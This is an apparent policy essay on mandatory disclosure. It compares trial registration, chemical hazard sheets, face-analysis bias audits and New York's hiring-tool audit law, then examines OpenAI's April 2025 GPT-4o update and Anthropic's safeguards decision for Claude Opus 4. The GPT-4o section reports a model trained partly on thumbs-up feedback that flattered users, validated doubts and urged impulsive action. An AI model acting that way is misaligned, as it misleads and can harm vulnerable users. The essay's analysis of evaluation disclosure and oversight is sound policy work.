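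Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease from around the time registration began. The main US government funder of heart research had supported all of them. None of the trials published before 2000 had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

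| Effect on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |
| All trials | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials that showed a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. A likely reason is that researchers used to have more freedom to choose which result to call the main one. Suppose a drug does nothing, and its researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.975^{20}$, or about 40%. Researchers who can pick the main outcome after seeing the results will therefore often be able to report a benefit.

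Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the declared one, which fits this explanation. If their researchers had been able to lead with those findings, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin checked other explanations for the fall. About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival treatment, which would have made a benefit harder to show. Industry involvement was common in the later trials, but it should have made positive results more likely. Researchers may already have made the easy discoveries in heart medicine, and this is harder to rule out because there are no unregistered trials from after 2000 for comparison. Of the 25 later trials, 18 started before the database opened in 2000,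 so their researchers can only have registered them partway through. Registration probably explains a good part of the fall, but the study can't show how much.

An AI developer hopes for the opposite result, a model without a dangerous ability, but it can select outcomes in the same way, by building its summary around the most reassuring tests. The summary would be much harder to slant if the developer had to declare beforehand which tests it would run, how hard it would try to bring out the ability, and what score would count as crossing a threshold. This would strengthen the second step, recording, before anyone had a result to protect.

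Kaplan and Irvin measured only what researchers reported, so their figures don't show that patients received safer drugs, though doctors presumably prescribe better when fewer of the results they rely on are false positives.

### Missing trial results

The duty to submit results has changed behaviour a lot without producing full compliance. *Design, reporting, and research focus of neurology and psychiatry drug trials (2020–2023)* found that about 20% of completed trials in those fields reported results in the database before the 2007 law, and about 60% have done so since. The average delay is still around 12 months. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that 46% of 1,091 trials had posted results there, and contrasts this with 77% in earlier research on trials covered by a legal or funding mandate. Those trials also differ from the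 others in other ways, so the mandate can't account for the whole gap.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), which enforces the law, found that 29.6% of trials that were past their deadline and very likely subject to the law had no results in the database. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about some 3,000 trials.

Besides sending reminders, the FDA can fine sponsors up to $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors Regarding Unpublished Clinical Trial*. At that rate, a sponsor whose trial is a year late could owe about $5.5 million. But *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, from the law firm McDermott, counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices of noncompliance and no fines. The FDA began publishing the preliminary warnings after a campaign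 group petitioned it, but would not commit to fining anybody, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. It sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October 2026, according to Russo (2026), *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

Roughly seven in ten trials report their results as required, even though nobody has ever been fined for failing to do so. The missing results may not be a random selection. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, says companies too often suppress unfavourable results, in which case the public record is worse than a 70% rate suggests. Some of the gap is surely neglect, since academic researchers with no share price to protect also fail to report. Mild pressure doesn't seem to close the gap quickly. The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines contacted 39 sponsors with poor records, and its *FDAAA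 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* puts the average rise in compliance over the following months at 2.17%.

The 29.6% figure exists only because sponsors had already registered their trials, which lets the FDA count those with missing results. If an AI developer runs forty evaluations and reports thirty, outsiders and most of the developer's own staff have no list to check the reports against. A register of planned evaluations would let staff notice the missing ten, even if only employees could read it.

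Drug companies keep running trials despite the registration and reporting rules because they can't sell a new drug without testing it. If testing weren't separately required, those rules would probably discourage some trials.

### Warnings for workers who handle chemicals

The closest precedent for telling an AI company's staff about dangerous capabilities is a rule for factories. In 1972 a government survey found that about 25 million American workers might be exposed to hazardous substances. For 90% of the chemicals in the workplaces surveyed, neither employers nor workers knew what the trade-name products contained. A sick worker might be able to tell a doctor only that they worked with "the 203 stock".

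In 1983 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its Hazard Communication Standard, which covered manufacturing first and other industries from 1987. Chemical makers and importers must evaluate whether their products are hazardous, label the containers and write a data sheet on the dangers and precautions. Employers must keep the sheets where workers can read them and train workers to use them. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1994), a later version of the rule, describes this as a "right-to-know" that will reduce illness and injury. The rule doesn't require employers to replace a dangerous chemical because of what its data sheet contains.

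Many of the sheets were inaccurate or hard to understand. *Improving Workplace Hazard Communication*, by Elena Fagotto and Archon Fung in Issues in Science and Technology, describes OSHA-sponsored research which found that workers understood only about 60% of the health and safety information. In one study, only 11% of sheets were accurate in all the sections on health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. Chemical makers evaluated their own products, and OSHA rarely checked their work, according to *Occupational Safety & Health* (1991), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. About 55% of the employers who received the sheets told the GAO that most were too technical for a typical worker.

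Simpler warnings don't fully solve this. International rules have since introduced standard hazard symbols, and *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* tested 11 of them on 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran. The cleaners understood only two well enough to meet the usual standard for safety signs. The sample was small and came from one city, but the cleaners did work with chemicals.

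Many employers also didn't comply, often because they had barely heard of the rule. GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1992) gave a fuller account of the agency's survey of about 2,000 employers than its first report had. It estimated that 52% of employers in the industries it covered weren't meeting key requirements about eight years after OSHA first issued the rule.

Among the employers who did seem to comply, though, the rule had an effect that matters here:

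- About 30% had replaced a hazardous chemical with a less hazardous one because of something on a data sheet.
- About 56% reported a great improvement in the information available and in managers' awareness of hazards.
- About 17% believed that injuries had fallen, and 1% believed that they had risen. Most saw no effect on injuries, morale or productivity.

The swaps that the 30% reported are the kind of safer revision that matters for AI, because employers made them in response to what a disclosure contained. If no other employers made such a swap, the 30% amount to about one in seven employers overall. The evidence is much weaker than for mines because employers reported their own behavior, the GAO had no comparison group, and the survey did not count injuries before and after.

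Employers used the sheets more than the workers the rule was written for. Fagotto and Fung report that workers tended to consult them after somebody had fallen ill or been hurt, while employers used them to choose safer materials, perhaps to limit their legal liability. Employers switched materials when it wasn't too expensive, like the firm in the earlier worked example that repairs a fault only below a certain price. In the steel, petrochemical and car industries, unions read the information and pressed employers to change materials, but only about 13% of American workers belonged to a union.

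If AI companies follow the same pattern, a report sent to two hundred employees may have most of its effect through the few managers who have to deal with it. Most of the employees might skim it, but the head of a product team who learns from it that a cheap filter would remove most of the danger could ask for the filter. Other staff could do more with the report if, like the unions, they had someone with the time and skill to interpret it.

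AI engineers can read a technical report more easily than factory workers can, though the engineers in Cowgill's study did worse after reading a paper meant to help them. A company that needs engineers' skills also has reason to listen to them. But a worker who learns that a solvent is toxic can protect himself with gloves, while an engineer who learns that a model can help make a pathogen is in no more danger than anybody else and can do little alone except object. Workers' self-interest may have helped the chemical rule, but a duty to inform AI staff would have to rely more on conscience.

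### Few developers, unsettled tests and disasters that haven't happened

Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, which should make a disclosure duty easier to enforce because a regulator could monitor each one closely. The chemical rule covers more than five million workplaces, according to *Hazard Communication Standard*, OSHA's paperwork for a recent revision, and the FDA has to oversee thousands of sponsors. But having so few developers would also make it hard to find out whether the duty was working. Christensen and colleagues needed thousands of mines to detect a change of 11% to 13%, and could compare them with many more that the law didn't affect.

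Mine safety records were also obscure before the law, whereas journalists and rival companies read an AI developer's system cards on the day they come out. Repeating published results to the same readers would probably have less effect than disclosure had on mine owners. The effect should be larger for results that never reach a system card, such as tests of models the company uses only internally.

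Mine inspectors compare what they see with written rules, and heart researchers can name their main outcome years ahead because doctors agree that deaths and strokes matter. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement on what to measure, and a test that was hard for one model may be easy for the next. If developers had to declare their tests in advance, the tests could be out of date within months, or developers could train their models to pass them. Drug researchers can still report unexpected findings as secondary results. An AI register would need to allow this too, because some of the most worrying discoveries are ones nobody planned to look for.

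The biggest difference between mines and AI is whether the harm can be counted. Miners get hurt every week, so researchers could check whether injuries fell along with citations. The fall in injuries makes the mine study convincing, because a company can improve its inspection record without making anybody safer. Some AI harms have already happened, including the Hugging Face breach, but the deaths that thresholds for biological weapons are meant to prevent haven't. When a developer reports that a retrained model now helps two novices in ten rather than seven, there are no injuries to count, so an outsider has to judge the fix by the same kind of test that found the fault.

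## Published bias tests of commercial AI systems

Outsiders have checked AI companies' fixes before by repeating the test that found the fault, though the fault was bias rather than a dangerous capability. Programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with anyone else. The companies improved the programs within months of researchers publishing the figures. New York City has since required employers that use hiring software to have it tested for bias, but few have published a result.

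### Face analysis before and after publication

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft's research arm, tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (whose product is called Face++). In two photo collections commonly used for such tests, about 80% and 86% of the people were light-skinned, so a good overall score could hide poor results for everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru instead used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and reported errors separately for four groups.

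They ran the tests in spring 2017 and gave the companies their results before publishing them in February 2018. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the programs again in August 2018 and added programs from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the share of faces that each program labelled with the wrong gender.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
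|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Microsoft, 2018 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Face++, 2017 | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Face++, 2018 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| IBM, 2017 | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| IBM, 2018 | 17.0% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| Amazon, 2018 | 31.4% | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Kairos, 2018 | 22.5% | 1.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

All three companies named in the first study released new versions within seven months. Among the roughly 270 darker-skinned women in the collection, Microsoft's errors fell from about 56 to 4 and IBM's from about 94 to 46. Those changes are far too large to be chance. Amazon misclassified about 85 of the same women, not much better than IBM and Face++ had done a year earlier.

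### How much of the improvement came from publication

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving, from an even worse starting point. The mine safety study had data on both groups of mines from before and after the law, but the comparison companies here have results only from after the bias study. Still, ordinary progress is unlikely to explain all of the improvement at the companies tested in 2017. Face++ cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by nearly 90% in little over a year, and IBM presented its new version as a response to the bias study.

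Amazon and Kairos had six months to read the same news coverage and run a similar test on their own products. Either they didn't run one or they hadn't yet fixed the problems they found. This suggests that a company responds much more to its own bad result than to a rival's, though two companies are weak evidence.

The retest may also make the named companies' programs look better than they are, because the companies knew what kind of photographs they had failed on and could train for them. A program that does well on well-lit portraits of politicians may still fail on a blurred image from a security camera. Results can also depend heavily on who runs the test. IBM put the new version's error rate for darker-skinned women at about 3.5%, which on its own would suggest the problem was nearly solved, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had used a similar set of portraits that it assembled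 itself. Part of the gap may come from how each test treated answers the program was unsure of.

The first study may also have changed how the American government tests face recognition. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that the government's standards institute had run regular tests of vendors' systems for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did measure them, the systems misidentified Asian and African American people as much as 100 times as often as they did white men. (That test covered recognising who somebody is, a different task from guessing their gender.)

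### What the companies did with the products

Amazon at first disputed the follow-up, arguing that the researchers had used an old version of its software and that guessing gender is a different function from the face matching it sold to police. Dozens of AI researchers signed a letter defending the study and asking Amazon to stop selling the software to police. Amazon did not stop until June 2020, at first for one year and later indefinitely.

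IBM left the market for general-purpose face recognition in the same week, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it. Raji, Xu and colleagues count voluntary moratoriums among the effects of outside scrutiny, and the bias studies had given campaigners their best numbers. But the protests over the police killing of George Floyd probably explain the timing, since all three announcements came within days of each other during those protests, more than a year after the second study. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guessed gender, age and emotion.

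Megvii fixed the one fault the test measured, and its Face++ program improved more than any other on darker-skinned women. But a better score does not always make a program safer, because more accurate face analysis does not protect the people it is used against. In 2019 the American government put Megvii on a trade blacklist over its alleged part in the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

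### A legal duty to publish

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated hiring tools, software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it that July.

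The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though not as proof. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Employers must test the tool, record the results and disclose them, but they decide whether to change it or stop using it. Concerns about reputation, lost applicants or lawsuits under other laws may affect that decision.

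Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked how many employers had published audits or notices to applicants. In autumn 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and spent up to half an hour on each employer's website and job listings. Of 391 employers, the students found an audit for 18, a notice for 13, and both for 11. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. Some employers may also have posted audits that the students couldn't find, but audits that hard to find are of little use to applicants.

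Most of the 391 employers may not have broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. Two employers can use the same software and only one be required to have it audited, because their managers describe the hiring process differently. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is hiding a bad result.

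When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One posted an audit on its website with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. The law changed that employer's behaviour, but applicants may not be better off, since human recruiters can also be biased and the law doesn't require audits of them.

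### Employers who tested and kept quiet

Auditors provide better evidence of avoidance. In interviews for a companion study, several said that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post the audits. Others said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the 0.8 rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below 0.8. One employer had posted an audit with low ratios for two groups but took it down before the study began, and didn't answer when the researchers asked why.

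These employers had results but did not publish them, and the penalty for withholding them was low. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients that breaking Local Law 144 is safer than complying, although they had no direct evidence of such advice. Corporate lawyers similarly advise clients against putting dangers in writing.

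Employers with bad results also benefit from staying silent because, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model, they look the same as employers that never tested. Silence hides them even better in New York, because a silent employer there may not use hiring software at all. About 95% of employers publish nothing, so an applicant has no reason to find silence suspicious.

Some clients who did face their results were slow to accept them. One auditor compared the process to the stages of grief, starting with the client insisting that it must have sent the wrong data. The interviews also showed that some companies had begun to discuss their AI tools in new ways because an audit gave staff a document to talk about, a benefit that a search of websites could not detect. Wright and colleagues think these discussions are the most likely way for the law to change the industry.

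### What the published audits contain

In a later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 documents. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 had posted one, although nearly all of them use software to manage job applications. Audits are due every year, but the researchers could match only 13 of 25 documents from 2023 with a successor from 2024. Some employers had replaced the old audit at the same web address, which erased the earlier figures.

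In this collection, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure and the earlier study's nine in 386 count different things, because one audit can report dozens of ratios. The 53% figure weakens the idea that employers publish only favorable results. The law did not require employers to do anything about a low ratio.

Many of the better published results are weak evidence that a tool is unbiased. Auditors may use invented test data when an employer has too few real records. At least one audit gave imaginary applicants scores from a random-number function, so it couldn't find bias in the hiring tool, which never scored anyone. The rules also let an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, so the published ratios may include little or none of its own hiring. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in the audits of several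 well-known employers that used the same vendor.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants hadn't given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84, and rejects another 20 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 20 were women, the tool advanced 42 of 120 women and the ratio falls to 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the worst case for each published ratio and found that 70% could have been below 0.8. The true share is probably much lower, because the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share was 28%.

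None of these shortcuts need break the law, and readers of an audit would need a good deal of technical detail to notice them.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The city at first relied on complaints, but applicants could hardly complain about software they didn't know had been used to assess them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

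The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DCWP had found one violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible ones. Some of the 17 might not be violations, because an employer might still show that its tool falls outside the law. But the gap shows that a careful review could find many of the problems. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP has agreed to most of the recommendations. They work for a firm that sells these audits, so they have an interest in employers expecting a crackdown.

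The agency has since become more aggressive generally. Sam Levine, who formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450 and create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October the agency proposed a rule that would prevent companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer laws by blaming the technology they used. Levine's strategy relies heavily on enforcing existing laws against AI companies, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

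Little of this enforcement has visibly reached hiring tools so far. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they wrote in 2025, and the agency's largest settlement of 2026, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay. The law firm WilmerHale still advises clients to list their automated hiring tools now. If the agency starts bringing cases, employers will have more reason to comply, and the low rate of publication in 2023 and 2024 may turn out to reflect weak enforcement more than any flaw in mandatory disclosure.

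### Why the voluntary test did better

Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test and didn't need their permission. Anyone could buy access to the programs and submit photographs, so Microsoft couldn't avoid the test by claiming that its product wasn't a face-analysis tool. In New York, by contrast, the employer decides whether the audit requirement applies to it, then hires and pays the auditor. Before the law took effect, civil-society groups warned the city that employers would use its narrow definition to exempt themselves. Wright and colleagues would define the tools by what they do, so that any software that ranks applicants would be covered, however an employer claims to use it.

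Raji and Buolamwini also repeated the test on the same portraits and published the new numbers beside the old ones, which gave the companies a reason to fix the fault rather than just promise to fix it. Nobody repeats tests this way for hiring tools. The city doesn't collect the audits in one place, and an employer's figures can change from one year to the next because the auditor picked different data.

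The face-analysis tests embarrassed the companies that had built the programs, which probably mattered just as much. IBM and Microsoft had the engineers and the data to retrain the programs. They were also better placed than the engineers in Cowgill's experiment, where a warning about bias did little for people who didn't know how to remove it. Most employers rent their hiring software and can't alter it, and auditors said vendors made it hard even to get the data for an audit. An employer with a bad result can complain to the vendor, stop using the tool or say nothing, and saying nothing is the easiest. The law applies to employers partly because the city has no authority over software companies elsewhere.

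This comparison favours voluntary tests more than it should. *Gender Shades* is famous because companies responded to it, and nobody has counted the outside tests that vendors ignored. Amazon at first disputed its results. Fixing the fault also cost companies little, since better training data made the programs more accurate for everybody and so more attractive to customers. A developer that has to delay a model or make it refuse more requests doesn't get that benefit.

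Outsiders can't easily test for dangerous capabilities the way they test for bias. They can test what a released model will do, but they need the developer's cooperation to find out what it could do without its safeguards, or to test a model used only inside the company. Publishing the full test could also teach someone how to make a weapon. A legal duty may be the only way to get results for these dangers, so its scope matters a great deal. The few companies that train the largest models will find it harder than New York's employers did to argue that a law about such models doesn't apply to them, but they can still dispute which tests it requires and how much effort they must put into them.

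## Warnings about GPT-4o and test results for Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, even though its testers thought something was wrong with it. The company withdrew the update within days. That same spring, Anthropic's testers couldn't rule out before release that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help a novice make a biological weapon, and the company released it with heavier safeguards than any of its earlier models.

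In both cases the warning reached the people who decided on the release, so the difference arose at the fourth of the five steps. This may be because Anthropic had agreed in advance how it would respond to a worrying result and OpenAI hadn't.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI updates its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering people and telling them what they want to hear).

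Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a hopeless business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal counts for 90%, the honest answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.63. If it counts for 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.65, and the model learns to flatter even though nobody at the company wanted it to.

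The update did well on almost everything OpenAI measured. Its results on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

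People who tried the model by hand were less happy. Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model, which the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that HH had felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team named the problem on Slack but failed to record it in the formal review. OpenAI also had a reason to describe the warning as vaguer than it was.

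OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, though it was working on one. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. The omission looks more like neglect than wilful ignorance, because OpenAI added the test after the launch, once the gap became obvious.

The managers therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update that had scored well because some testers disliked it. They launched it, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which is more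 dangerous than flattery. Late on Sunday the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's rollback didn't fully fix GPT-4o's sycophancy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), Altman had admitted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the version OpenAI restored was one of those. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

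OpenAI also changed its release rules. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had focused mainly on harm by malicious users, and results on problems such as deception served mostly to track progress. The company now promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good
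- make sycophancy tests part of the release process
- let volunteers try some models before launch
- announce small updates as well as large ones, and list their known limitations.

User complaints led to these safer revisions, after the testers' doubts had failed to stop the launch. Public pressure worked quickly here because any user could see the fault within minutes. Users would not notice as easily that a model had become better at helping to make a pathogen.

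### Growth targets and launch decisions

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, a decision that was controversial inside the company at the time. By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI says it watches this figure because people return to a product that is useful to them.

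A figure like this has a big advantage over a tester's opinion in a launch meeting because it arrives quickly, looks objective and bears directly on revenue. A comment like "it felt off" comes with no estimate of how many people would be harmed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks.

The figure could also have been misleading. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't prove ChatGPT harmed them. Even so, a company that measures success by how often people return will count these users as successes.

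Rare harms are also hard to detect in an A/B test. After a later release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people among 800 million users, but only about seven in a test group of 10,000. Many of these people would presumably have shown the same signs without ChatGPT, so a harmful change might add only one or two cases. A small rise in daily use, by contrast, would be easy to detect.

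The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't have caused most of these cases. But they show the risks of a general tendency that the testers had noticed in one of its more extreme forms.

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less validating than GPT-4o. Psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two and found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users thought it was cold. In October Turley, the head of the product, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, saying that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot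 wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked in the message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Turley was now telling staff who had heard about the risks of an engaging chatbot that it needed to be more engaging.

OpenAI also faced pressure from rivals. AP reported that in December, shortly after Google released a strong new model, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo that put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other products. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The commercial reasons for launching HH had grown stronger, but none of this shows that OpenAI broke its new release rules.

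GPT-4o's history suggests how much the commercial cost matters. OpenAI tried to retire the model in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026, about ten months after the testers' warning, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, or roughly 100,000 people by Fortune (2026)'s estimate. The company gave falling use as the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

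Staff warnings seem to have had more influence when less money was at stake. In 2020, people were confiding in Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, so Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Some answers were disturbing. Employees argued about the app in memos and on Slack, OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Replika was one of many customers, while ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product.

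Telling a wider group of employees also had some effect. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation on protecting vulnerable users. Afterwards, colleagues described the experiences of relatives and friends and offered to help. Advocates of disclosure to staff hope for this response, but these employees were supporting a project that management already backed, which is much easier than opposing a launch.

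The internal discussions may also have legal consequences. In June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A Slack channel on sycophancy that predates the launch is the kind of evidence that hurt Meta in court.

### A rule that covered doubt

Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, about a month after the GPT-4o update. At the time, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sorted safeguards into levels. The baseline, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), included training models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft for any model that reached the threshold for helping novices make weapons of mass destruction.

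Anthropic explained that its rule required the stricter level if a model reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it. The stricter level could therefore apply to Opus 4 without tests proving that the model was dangerous.

In the main test, which resembled the biologist's exercise in the invented example, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, and 63% with Opus 4. Every participant made mistakes that would have caused their plan to fail.

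The table compares some results from Anthropic's system card for the models with the thresholds Anthropic used to judge them. For the planning trial, the figure is the ratio of participants' scores with Claude to scores without it.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | acceptable up to 2.8, significant extra risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| Virology task 1 | below 0.50 rules out the threshold, above 0.80 indicates it | 0.55 | 0.83 |
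| Virology task 2 | same as task 1 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | concern if as good as experts on more than 80% of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, and a company that wanted to avoid the cost of safeguards could have stopped there. Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out an unacceptable risk. This was sensible because each average had a margin of 13 points and the groups were very small. If the averages were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Deloitte's specialists also questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon.

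Other parts of the system card show how much room for judgement Anthropic kept. A virology test with images had a clear cutoff, the human expert average of 22.1%. Opus 4 passed it, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model released under the baseline safeguards, and Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer very informative. Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, which Anthropic said called for further evaluation, and its planning trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of the model. Anthropic still released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, based on the results as a whole. Although the threshold also covered chemical weapons, the company ran no chemical tests of its own because it prioritised biology, and relied partly on analysis by British and American government institutes.

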